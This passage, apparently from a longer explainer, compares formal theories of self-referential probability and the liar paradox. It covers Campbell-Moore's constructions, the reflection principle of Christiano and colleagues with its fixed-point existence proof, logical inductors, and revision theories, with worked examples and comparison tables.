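Campbell-Moore also develops a supervaluational version, which uses many complete interpretations of "probability" at once instead of leaving gaps in a single one. A person's state is a set of probability functions. The mapping replaces each function in the set with a new one, which gives the probability of each sentence when "probability" refers to the old function. A set is stable if the mapping leaves it unchanged.

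For the person who knows all the ordinary facts, a function that gives π probability 0 makes π true, so the mapping turns it into one that gives π probability 1. That function makes π false, so the mapping turns it back into one that gives π probability 0. Neither function is stable alone, but the set of both is, so her state for π is the set {0, 1}.

The probabilities in a stable set need not all be 0 or 1. In an example adapted from Caie, a basketball player is 90% sure that she is the type who makes a free throw if and only if her probability of making it is below 1/2. If she is not that type, she will make it whatever her probability is. If her probability is below 1/2, she makes it in both cases, so the new probability is 1. If it is 1/2 or more, she makes it only in the second case, so the new probability is 0.1. The stable set is therefore {0.1, 1}. The case of someone who can do a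 handstand only if she is confident of it is like the truth-teller, and has three stable sets: {0}, {1} and {0, 1}.

Every function in a stable set obeys the ordinary laws of probability, so all of them give "π or not π" probability 1. The set does not represent uncertainty about which function is right, because each function in {0, 1} implies that its own value for π is wrong. Many accounts of imprecise belief would require the set to include the numbers between 0 and 1 as well, but Campbell-Moore rejects that requirement because no function in the set leads to a value like 0.4.

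Campbell-Moore also reports an objection from Jack Spencer. If the whole set is the person's state of mind, an introspective person should be able to recognize it, and the conflict with introspection returns. For example, let ρ be true exactly when some function in her set gives ρ a probability below 1/2. If there is such a function, ρ is true and every function should give it 1. If there is none, ρ is false and every function should give it 0, so no set is stable for ρ. The language of Campbell-Moore's construction can't express ρ because it can't refer to the set, and she leaves the richer language to future work.

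### An assignment that describes itself

Christiano and colleagues keep classical logic and give each sentence a single number as its probability, but they don't require the system to describe its own probabilities exactly. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a post by MIRI, the research institute whose workshop produced the result, presents it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth.

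Start with a base theory Γ and add a new symbol, Pr, to its language. Let P be an assignment of probabilities to all sentences of the larger language, including those that contain Pr. P must be **coherent**, meaning that it obeys the usual laws and gives every theorem of Γ probability 1. Nothing yet connects the symbol Pr with the assignment P, which could be certain of φ and also certain that Pr(φ) = 0. The **reflection principle** makes the connection. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

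if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

It follows that if P assigns positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and P would assign probability 1 to that.

The principle covers only open intervals, so it lets P represent its own values to any number of decimal places, but never exactly. Let G be a sentence provably equivalent to "Pr(G) < p".

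- Suppose P(G) is below p. By the principle, P is certain that Pr(G) < p, which is equivalent to G. So P(G) = 1, which is not below p.
- Suppose P(G) is above p. Then P is certain that Pr(G) > p, so P(G) = 0, which is not above p.

P(G) must therefore be exactly p. There is no contradiction in this case, because every open interval around p contains numbers on both sides of it. P assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) being within a millionth of p, or a billionth, and still assigns probability p to "Pr(G) < p". In the announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky describes the case p = 0.3, in which the reasoner thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. "Tiny" means infinitesimal, since P assigns probability 0 to every ordinary positive distance.

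### Why such an assignment exists

The derivation shows what probability a reflective assignment must give G, but it doesn't prove that such an assignment exists. Christiano and colleagues prove existence using a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to mappings whose values are sets.

1. Treat each coherent assignment as a point in a cube with one dimension for every sentence. The set of these points is not empty, because Γ is consistent. It is convex, since a weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact, so limits never fall outside it.
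2. For each assignment P, collect all the sentences "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which a < P(φ) < b. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of everything in this collection. These are the assignments that describe P correctly.
3. f(P) is never empty. Γ doesn't mention Pr, so one can take any model of Γ and interpret Pr as P. Everything in the collection is then true, and the assignment that gives 1 to each truth of this model and 0 to each falsehood belongs to f(P).
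4. f(P) is convex, because averaging two assignments that are certain of a sentence gives another that is certain of it.
5. Suppose a sequence of assignments P_1, P_2, … approaches P, and assignments Q_1, Q_2, … that describe them correctly approach Q. Then Q describes P correctly. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does P_n(φ) from some point on. From then on Q_n is certain of "a < Pr(φ) < b", and so Q is too.

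By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to f(P). This assignment describes itself correctly.

Step 5 fails for exact values because P_n(φ) could approach 0.3 without equaling it. In that case, neither Q nor any Q_n would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) = 0.3.

For the liar alone, the mapping can be drawn as a graph. Every assignment that describes P gives G probability 1 if P(G) is below p, and 0 if P(G) is above p. If P(G) is exactly p, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph is the earlier jump with a vertical line filling the gap, and it meets the diagonal at p, which is the fixed point. The same graph gave the possible limit points of an inductor's prices, and these match the fixed points for every sentence of that kind. For a truth-teller, for example, the reflection principle allows only 0, p and 1.

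### Beside the inductor's derivation

The inductor's prices also end up near p because a price clearly above or below p would make itself wrong. But Christiano and colleagues require self-knowledge and then prove that something satisfies that requirement, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues require only that traders can't exploit the market, and derive approximate self-knowledge from that.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Logical inductor |
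|---|---|---|
| The liar | one sentence, G, about a fixed assignment | a new sentence each day about that day's price |
| Self-knowledge | within every margin, with certainty | within shrinking margins, with near certainty in the long run |
| Probability of the liar | exactly p | converges to p |
| Truth of the liar | false | true on infinitely many days and false on infinitely many others |

The last row assumes that Pr refers to P. Since P(G) equals p, it is not below p, so G is false. With p = 0.8, P gives a false sentence a probability of 80%, and there is no series of similar cases in which 80% turn out true. By contrast, when an inductor assigns 80% to liar sentences, the share of them that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

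P can even assign probability 1 to a false sentence. Let ε be provably equivalent to "Pr(ε) < 1". If P(ε) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(ε) < 1" and therefore to ε, which is a contradiction. So P(ε) is 1, and P also assigns probability 1 to the false sentence "Pr(ε) < 1". The error is infinitesimal, because P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(ε) > 1 − 1/n" for each positive whole number n. Yet P also assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(ε) is at most 1 − 1/n for some such n.

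Campbell-Moore considers this a serious flaw because it violates Gaifman's condition. Her ranges satisfy an adapted form of the condition if the weights of the worlds add up properly over infinite collections. This objection doesn't favor logical inductors, because their limiting prices also violate the condition.

### What P can't know about itself

P satisfies the reflection principle, but it can't assign positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies an inner version of that principle. The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves that this statement always gets probability 0. A short argument uses the sentence ε. P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(ε) < 1". If Pr also satisfied the reflection principle, it would assign probability 1 to "Pr(ε) < 1". If Pr were coherent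 too, it would assign probability 1 to the equivalent sentence ε, which contradicts "Pr(ε) < 1".

A weaker principle may avoid this problem. A later forum post, *Existence of distributions that are expectation reflective and know it*, requires only that P have accurate expected values for certain quantities. It offers a proof, not yet vetted when the post appeared, that P can then assign probability 1 to the claim that these expected values are accurate.

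### What a program can compute

No program can compute P, because the result of Mercier and colleagues that rules out computing P_∞ applies to every coherent assignment over arithmetic. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes a coherent assignment as the state of a reasoner who has thought forever. Kakutani's theorem, like Brouwer's, proves that a fixed point exists but gives no way to find it.

In *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat come as close as possible by constructing a reflective assignment that a program could compute if it had a device for telling whether any given program ever stops. An ordinary program can only approach its values in the limit. They also replace the new symbol Pr with a formula of arithmetic that defines the assignment, so sentences can describe the assignment in the same way that they describe an inductor.

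This replacement threatens step 3 of the existence proof. Γ places no constraints on a new symbol, but it might prove facts about a formula of arithmetic that rule out the behaviour the proof needs. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat therefore define the assignment so that it first searches for a proof in Γ that its outputs do not follow some finite pattern. If it finds one, it produces that pattern, making the proved statement false. A consistent Γ can't prove such a statement, so the search finds nothing and the assignment computes a reflective fixed point. The drawback is that Γ can prove almost nothing useful about the result.

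An inductor's limiting prices, P_∞, are also coherent and can be approached only by endless revision, but they need not be reflective. Garrabrant's inductor with the clause about inconsistency is a counterexample, because it gives a limiting price below 1 to the claim that a tautology's limiting price is above 0.9. A reflective assignment must also give exactly 0.8 to the liar about its own values, whereas the known theorems don't rule out a limiting price of 0.6 for the liar about P_∞.

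### When a difference is a disagreement

The entries below show how the theories treat a liar sentence with a threshold of 1/2. For Campbell-Moore's two versions, they describe the person who knows all the ordinary facts.

| | Kripke-style ranges | Sets of functions | Christiano and colleagues | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the liar | from 0 to 1 | {0, 1} | 1/2 | approaches 1/2 |
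| Probability of "the liar or its negation" | from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | approaches 1 |
| Self-description | exact, if stated with "true" | no function describes itself | within any margin | within a margin, in the long run |
| Computable | no | no | no | yes, each day's prices |

Neither of Campbell-Moore's versions can be computed, even by a program that revises its guesses forever, because both begin by assigning the correct truth value to every sentence of arithmetic, which no such program can do.

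The entries in the first row concern different sentences, so they aren't four answers to one question. Campbell-Moore's π is about a person's probabilities, while the inductor's χ_n is a sentence of arithmetic, to which her construction would immediately give 0 or 1. Conversely, one could give an inductor a theory that contains the symbol Pr and the sentence G. But if no axiom connects Pr with the inductor's prices, G is just another sentence that the theory can't decide, and its price settles somewhere between 0 and 1, not necessarily near 1/2.

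The theories also have different purposes. Kripke-style constructions start from the facts and the weights a person gives to possible worlds, and determine which claims about her probabilities have a settled status. The logical induction criterion is a standard for what to believe before working out the facts. So one can consistently hold that π has no settled status and that a reasoner with limited time should price χ_n near 1/2.

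The theories disagree about how an ideal reasoner, who has completed every possible deduction, should treat a liar sentence about her own probabilities. Christiano and colleagues let her assign it 1/2 if she accepts infinitesimal errors about those probabilities. Campbell-Moore's two versions give her a range or a pair of values, but she must give up either some classical laws or having a single opinion.

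The inductor's convergence to 1/2 is only weak evidence for the single number, because it depends on the traders' limited computing power, and an ideal reasoner has no such limit. If 1/2 is the right answer for her, the reason must be something like the reflection principle, which lets her know her own probability to any precision but not exactly.

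## How does this compare with revision theories?

Revision theories treat the definition of truth, or of probability, as a rule for correcting an earlier guess, and apply it repeatedly. They keep classical logic and give each sentence a single probability at each step, but a liar sentence's probability never stops changing. In one version, the probability of a liar sentence with threshold 0.8 tends to 0.8, as in logical induction, and the sentence is true at four out of five steps.

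### The ordinary liar flips at every stage

The philosophers Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently developed the revision theory of truth, and both published it in 1982. It starts with an arbitrary guess, called a hypothesis, about which sentences are true. This gives "true" a temporary meaning, under which every sentence that contains the word is either true or false. The next hypothesis is that the true sentences are exactly those that came out true under the previous one.

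A **revision sequence** is a series of hypotheses about which sentences are true, each calculated from the ones before it. Suppose the hypothesis at stage 0 counts nothing as true. The ordinary liar λ, equivalent to "λ is not true", then holds at stage 0, so the hypothesis at stage 1 counts it as true. That makes λ false at stage 1, so the hypothesis at stage 2 leaves it out, and λ holds again. The theory classifies λ as paradoxical because its truth value changes at every stage and never settles. Sentences that do settle are unproblematic. For example, "It is true that 0 = 0" is false at stage 0 but true from stage 1 onward.

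Each hypothesis is an ordinary interpretation of the language, so "λ or not λ" is true at every stage. But the mapping from one hypothesis to the next has no fixed point, so no stage can be singled out as the correct one. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore describes this as the drawback of staying fully classical.

### Revising by the last truth value

Let χ be equivalent to "the probability of χ is below 0.8", where the meaning of "probability" changes from stage to stage. Revising that meaning requires a rule for calculating new probabilities from earlier stages. The simplest rule sets a sentence's new probability to 1 if the sentence was true at the previous stage and 0 if it was false.

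If the initial guess for χ is 0, χ is true at stage 0, so its probability at stage 1 is 1. It is then false, so its probability at stage 2 is 0. The probabilities continue to alternate between 1 and 0, and their average tends to 1/2. Since 0 and 1 are on opposite sides of every threshold between them, a liar sentence with threshold 0.01 or 0.99 behaves the same way.

This rule is a special case of a revision theory for degrees of belief in Campbell-Moore's thesis. The theory uses the same weighted possible worlds as her Kripke-style construction, and a sentence's new probability is the total weight of the worlds where it was true at the previous stage. If heads comes up in worlds with a total weight of 3/4, heads has probability 3/4 from stage 1 on. But if the person's weights are the same in every world, χ is true in all of them or in none, so its probability still alternates between 1 and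 0.

The stable set {0, 1} for the liar contains both of these values at once, while a revision sequence goes through them in order.

### Revising by the frequency of truth

The second rule makes the new probability the fraction of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. Here are the first ten stages for χ, again starting from a guess of 0:

| Stage | True at earlier stages | Probability of χ | Is χ true? |
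|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 (guess) | yes |
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | yes |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | yes |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | no |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | yes |
| 7 | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | yes |
| 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | yes |
| 9 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | yes |

At stage 10, χ has been true 8 times out of 10, so its probability is exactly 0.8 again and it is false. From stage 5 on, χ is false at every multiple of 5 and true at the four stages in between.

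Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, states that the probability of a liar sentence with any threshold r converges to r under this rule. One can see why from a formula in her thesis. If the probability at stage n is x, the next probability is

x + (t − x)/(n + 1),

where t is 1 if the sentence is true at stage n and 0 if it is false. Below the threshold the sentence is true, so the probability rises. At or above the threshold it is false, so the probability falls. The steps shrink, so the probability overshoots by less and less. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the steps are always large enough in total to bring the probability back to the threshold.

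The initial guess makes almost no difference to χ. With a guess of 0.8 or more, χ is false at stage 0, and the pattern of one false stage and four true ones starts immediately. But for a truth-teller ("my probability is above 0.8"), a guess above 0.8 makes the sentence true at stage 0 and therefore at every later finite stage, and any other guess makes it false at all of them.

### What the frequency rule proves

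Campbell-Moore takes the frequency rule from work that Hannes Leitgeb published in 2012. He defines the probability of φ at stage n as the fraction of the stages from 0 to n − 1 at which φ is true. Her thesis uses the same definition for the finite stages, so the table follows both. Her example is the sentence "my probability is at most 1/2", which alternates between true and false while its probability runs 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 2/4, 3/5, 3/6 and so on.

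Leitgeb wanted a principle he had introduced in *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008), under which a rational person should give φ and "φ is true" the same degree of belief. Unlike Tarski's principle about truth values, this one is consistent, provided that the laws of probability apply only to finite combinations of sentences.

The frequency rule satisfies the principle in the limit. "φ is true" holds at a stage exactly when φ held at the stage before, so over n stages the number of stages at which each holds differs by at most one, and their frequencies differ by at most 1/n. The principle also determines the probability of the ordinary liar, λ. "λ is true" is equivalent to "not λ", so if λ and "λ is true" are equally probable, λ has probability 1/2. The last-truth-value rule violates the principle as much as possible, because at every stage from stage 2 on, one of λ and "λ is true"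 has probability 1 and the other has probability 0.

However, the frequency rule cannot represent ordinary uncertainty. If a coin landed heads, the sentence "the coin landed heads" is true at every stage of the revision sequence, so it has probability 1 from stage 1 on, even for someone who hasn't looked at the coin. Campbell-Moore therefore interprets these probabilities as something like a measure of how true a sentence is, not as degrees of belief.

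### Why the revision continues past infinity

Like the Kripke-style construction, revision needs infinitely many steps to settle the claim that "0 = 0", "it is true that 0 = 0" and so on are all true. If the first hypothesis counts nothing as true, this claim is false at every finite stage. Correcting it requires a stage after all the finite ones, which logicians call stage ω. Stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow it.

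The revision rule computes each stage from the one immediately before it, so it can't produce stage ω alone, because ω has no immediate predecessor. Stages like this are called **limit stages**. Gupta proposed that a limit stage should sum up the improvements made at earlier stages. The usual precise version of this proposal covers only sentences whose values have settled. If a sentence has the same value at every earlier stage from some point on, it keeps that value at the limit.

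Campbell-Moore argues that the usual criterion is too weak for probabilities. The probability of χ gets ever closer to 0.8, but it never settles on one value, because it drops below 0.8 after every false stage. The usual criterion would therefore allow any probability at stage ω, even 0.1. She proposes that a limit stage should have every suitable property that all stages have from some point on. For χ, these properties include having a probability from 0.79 to 0.81, from 0.799 to 0.801, and so on, so its probability at stage ω must be exactly 0.8.

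Campbell-Moore uses only **closed** properties, which are those that can't be lost by passing to a limit. Being at most 1 is a closed property, but being below 1 isn't, because a probability that runs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on is below 1 at every stage and has 1 as its limit. She proves that some hypothesis always has all the closed properties that the earlier stages brought about.

At stage ω, χ has a probability of 0.8, so it is false. The count of true stages then restarts, because there is no ordinary frequency over infinitely many stages. The probability of χ is 0 at stage ω + 1, then rises through 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 back to 4/5 at stage ω + 5. Campbell-Moore notes the oddity that every sentence has a probability of 0 or 1 immediately after a limit stage.

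The fresh start causes a problem at ω², the first stage after all of ω, 2ω, 3ω and so on. After each of these limits, the probability of χ drops below 0.79 again, for the last time at the 76th stage, so it never stays between 0.79 and 0.81 all the way up to ω². In her thesis, Campbell-Moore solves this by ignoring finitely many stages after each limit, which makes the probability at ω² exactly 0.8.

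She proves several results about the revision sequences in her thesis:

- Such a sequence exists for every initial guess.
- At every stage after the first, the probabilities obey the ordinary laws for finite combinations of sentences.
- At every limit stage, φ and "φ is true" have exactly the same probability.
- Infinitely many hypotheses are permissible at each limit stage.

The last result uses a sentence whose frequency never converges. The sentence is true when its probability is below 0.4, false when its probability is above 0.6, and otherwise keeps its previous truth value. Its probability therefore swings between about 0.4 and 0.6 forever, and the criterion allows any value in that range at stage ω. Campbell-Moore's existence proof gives no method for choosing among these values. She sees the criterion as a way to test whether a given series counts as a revision sequence, not as a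 way to construct one.

She uses a theorem of Vann McGee to show that the limit stages also have a flaw. Let γ be a sentence equivalent to the claim that at least one sentence in the list "γ is true", "it is true that γ is true", and so on, is false. At every limit stage, each sentence in the list has probability 1, but so does the claim that at least one of them is false. This violates Gaifman's condition, as do the inductor's limiting prices and the reflective assignment of Christiano and colleagues.

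### Measuring how often a sentence is true

A sentence that is false at every thousandth stage and true at all others never settles on a truth value, so the revision theory of truth puts it in the same class as the liar. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) aim to distinguish such sentences by how often they are true. Their language contains the word "true" but no symbol for probability, and they measure the frequency from outside the language, over all stages up to some limit stage that may be far beyond ω.

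They start with finite samples of stages, since a sentence has an ordinary frequency in each one. To combine the samples, they use an **ultrafilter**, which specifies which collections of samples count as "enough". Either a collection counts or the collection of all remaining samples does, but not both. A sentence has probability r if, for every margin, its frequency is within that margin of r in enough samples. Every sentence then has a probability, and these probabilities obey the laws for finite combinations.

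A sentence's probability can depend on the ultrafilter. The liar is true at every second finite stage, so an ultrafilter that favours samples containing only those stages gives it probability 1. To prevent this, Campbell-Moore and colleagues consider ultrafilters that favour samples made up of long runs of consecutive stages. The liar then has probability 1/2, and φ and "φ is true" always have the same probability. They also prove that if a series of truth values eventually repeats a finite pattern, its probability is the proportion of that pattern that is true. For example, repeating true, true, false forever gives 2/3. They leave sentences about probability to later work, but this result applies to any series of truth values, so the pattern of χ at the finite stages gives 4/5.

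An ultrafilter can also give early stages no weight. This matters for the claim that all the sentences built from "0 = 0" are true, which is false at every finite stage but true from stage ω + 1 on. Frequencies over the finite stages alone would give this claim probability 0.

Campbell-Moore and colleagues stress that these are not degrees of belief, but they suggest that a person's degrees of belief should be weighted averages of such measures, and that someone who knows the correct measure should adopt it. That person would then believe the ordinary liar sentence to degree 1/2.

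### The same sentence again, or a new one each day

Logical induction and the frequency rule both keep classical logic, and both connect a liar sentence's threshold with how often the sentence is true. The frequency rule gives a firmer result on this point, since the fraction of true stages always converges to 0.8. For an inductor, the fraction of true liar sentences keeps returning to 0.8 but might not converge.

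But the two approaches count different things. A revision sequence repeatedly evaluates one sentence as the meaning of "probability" changes, and none of the sentence's truth values is final. An inductor gets a new sentence of arithmetic, χ_n, each day, and the truth value of each χ_n is fixed.

Suppose a market used the frequency rule to set prices. Each day, it would price the new liar sentence, which refers to its own price, at the fraction of earlier liar sentences that were true, starting at 0. The prices and truth values would be those in the table. In the long run, a trader who always bought or always sold would break even on average.

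This market is easy to exploit because, after the first few days, exactly every fifth sentence is false. A trader can earn an average of about 32 cents a day just by counting the days. An inductor's liar sentences have no such usable pattern, so only traders with enough time to compute the inductor's prices in advance can earn that much.

Even a trader who ignored the day number could beat the frequency market by watching its prices. On true days, the gap between the price and 80 cents shrinks only as 1/n, so a trader with margins of 1/n² can eventually buy a full share on each of those days. An inductor's prices approach the threshold much faster, so its traders can't do this.

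Predictability is not a defect in a revision theory, because no stage is the actual one and so there is no need for a degree of belief about whether χ is true at stage 7. Predictability does matter if frequencies are used as degrees of belief about a series of separate facts. Campbell-Moore and colleagues discuss a sentence whose truth value changes only at stages 3, 9, 27 and further powers of 3. The fraction of stages at which it is true repeatedly rises to at least 2/3 and falls to at most 1/3, so the finite stages don't determine a single frequency. If there were instead a separate sentence for each n, stating the truth value at stage n, an inductor would price each one close to $1 or $0, because it is easy to work out which powers of 3 a number lies between.

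No program can fully carry out either kind of revision, for the same reason as with the Kripke-style theories, but the pattern of χ alone is easy to compute.

The table below shows how each theory treats a liar sentence with threshold 0.8. All entries except the inductor's assume that all ordinary facts are settled.

| Theory | Value for the liar | Logic | Computable? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
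| Logical inductor | approaches 0.8 | classical | yes, each day's prices | guarantees for any particular day |
| Kripke-style ranges | from 0 to 1 | three-valued | no | single values and some laws of probability |
| Kripke-style sets of functions | {0, 1} | classical for each function | no | a single opinion |
| Reflection principle | exactly 0.8 | classical | no | exact knowledge of one's own probabilities |
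| Revision by last truth value | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | classical at each stage | no | a final value and any link to the threshold |
| Revision by frequency | tends to 0.8 | classical at each stage | no | a correct stage and uncertainty about ordinary facts |
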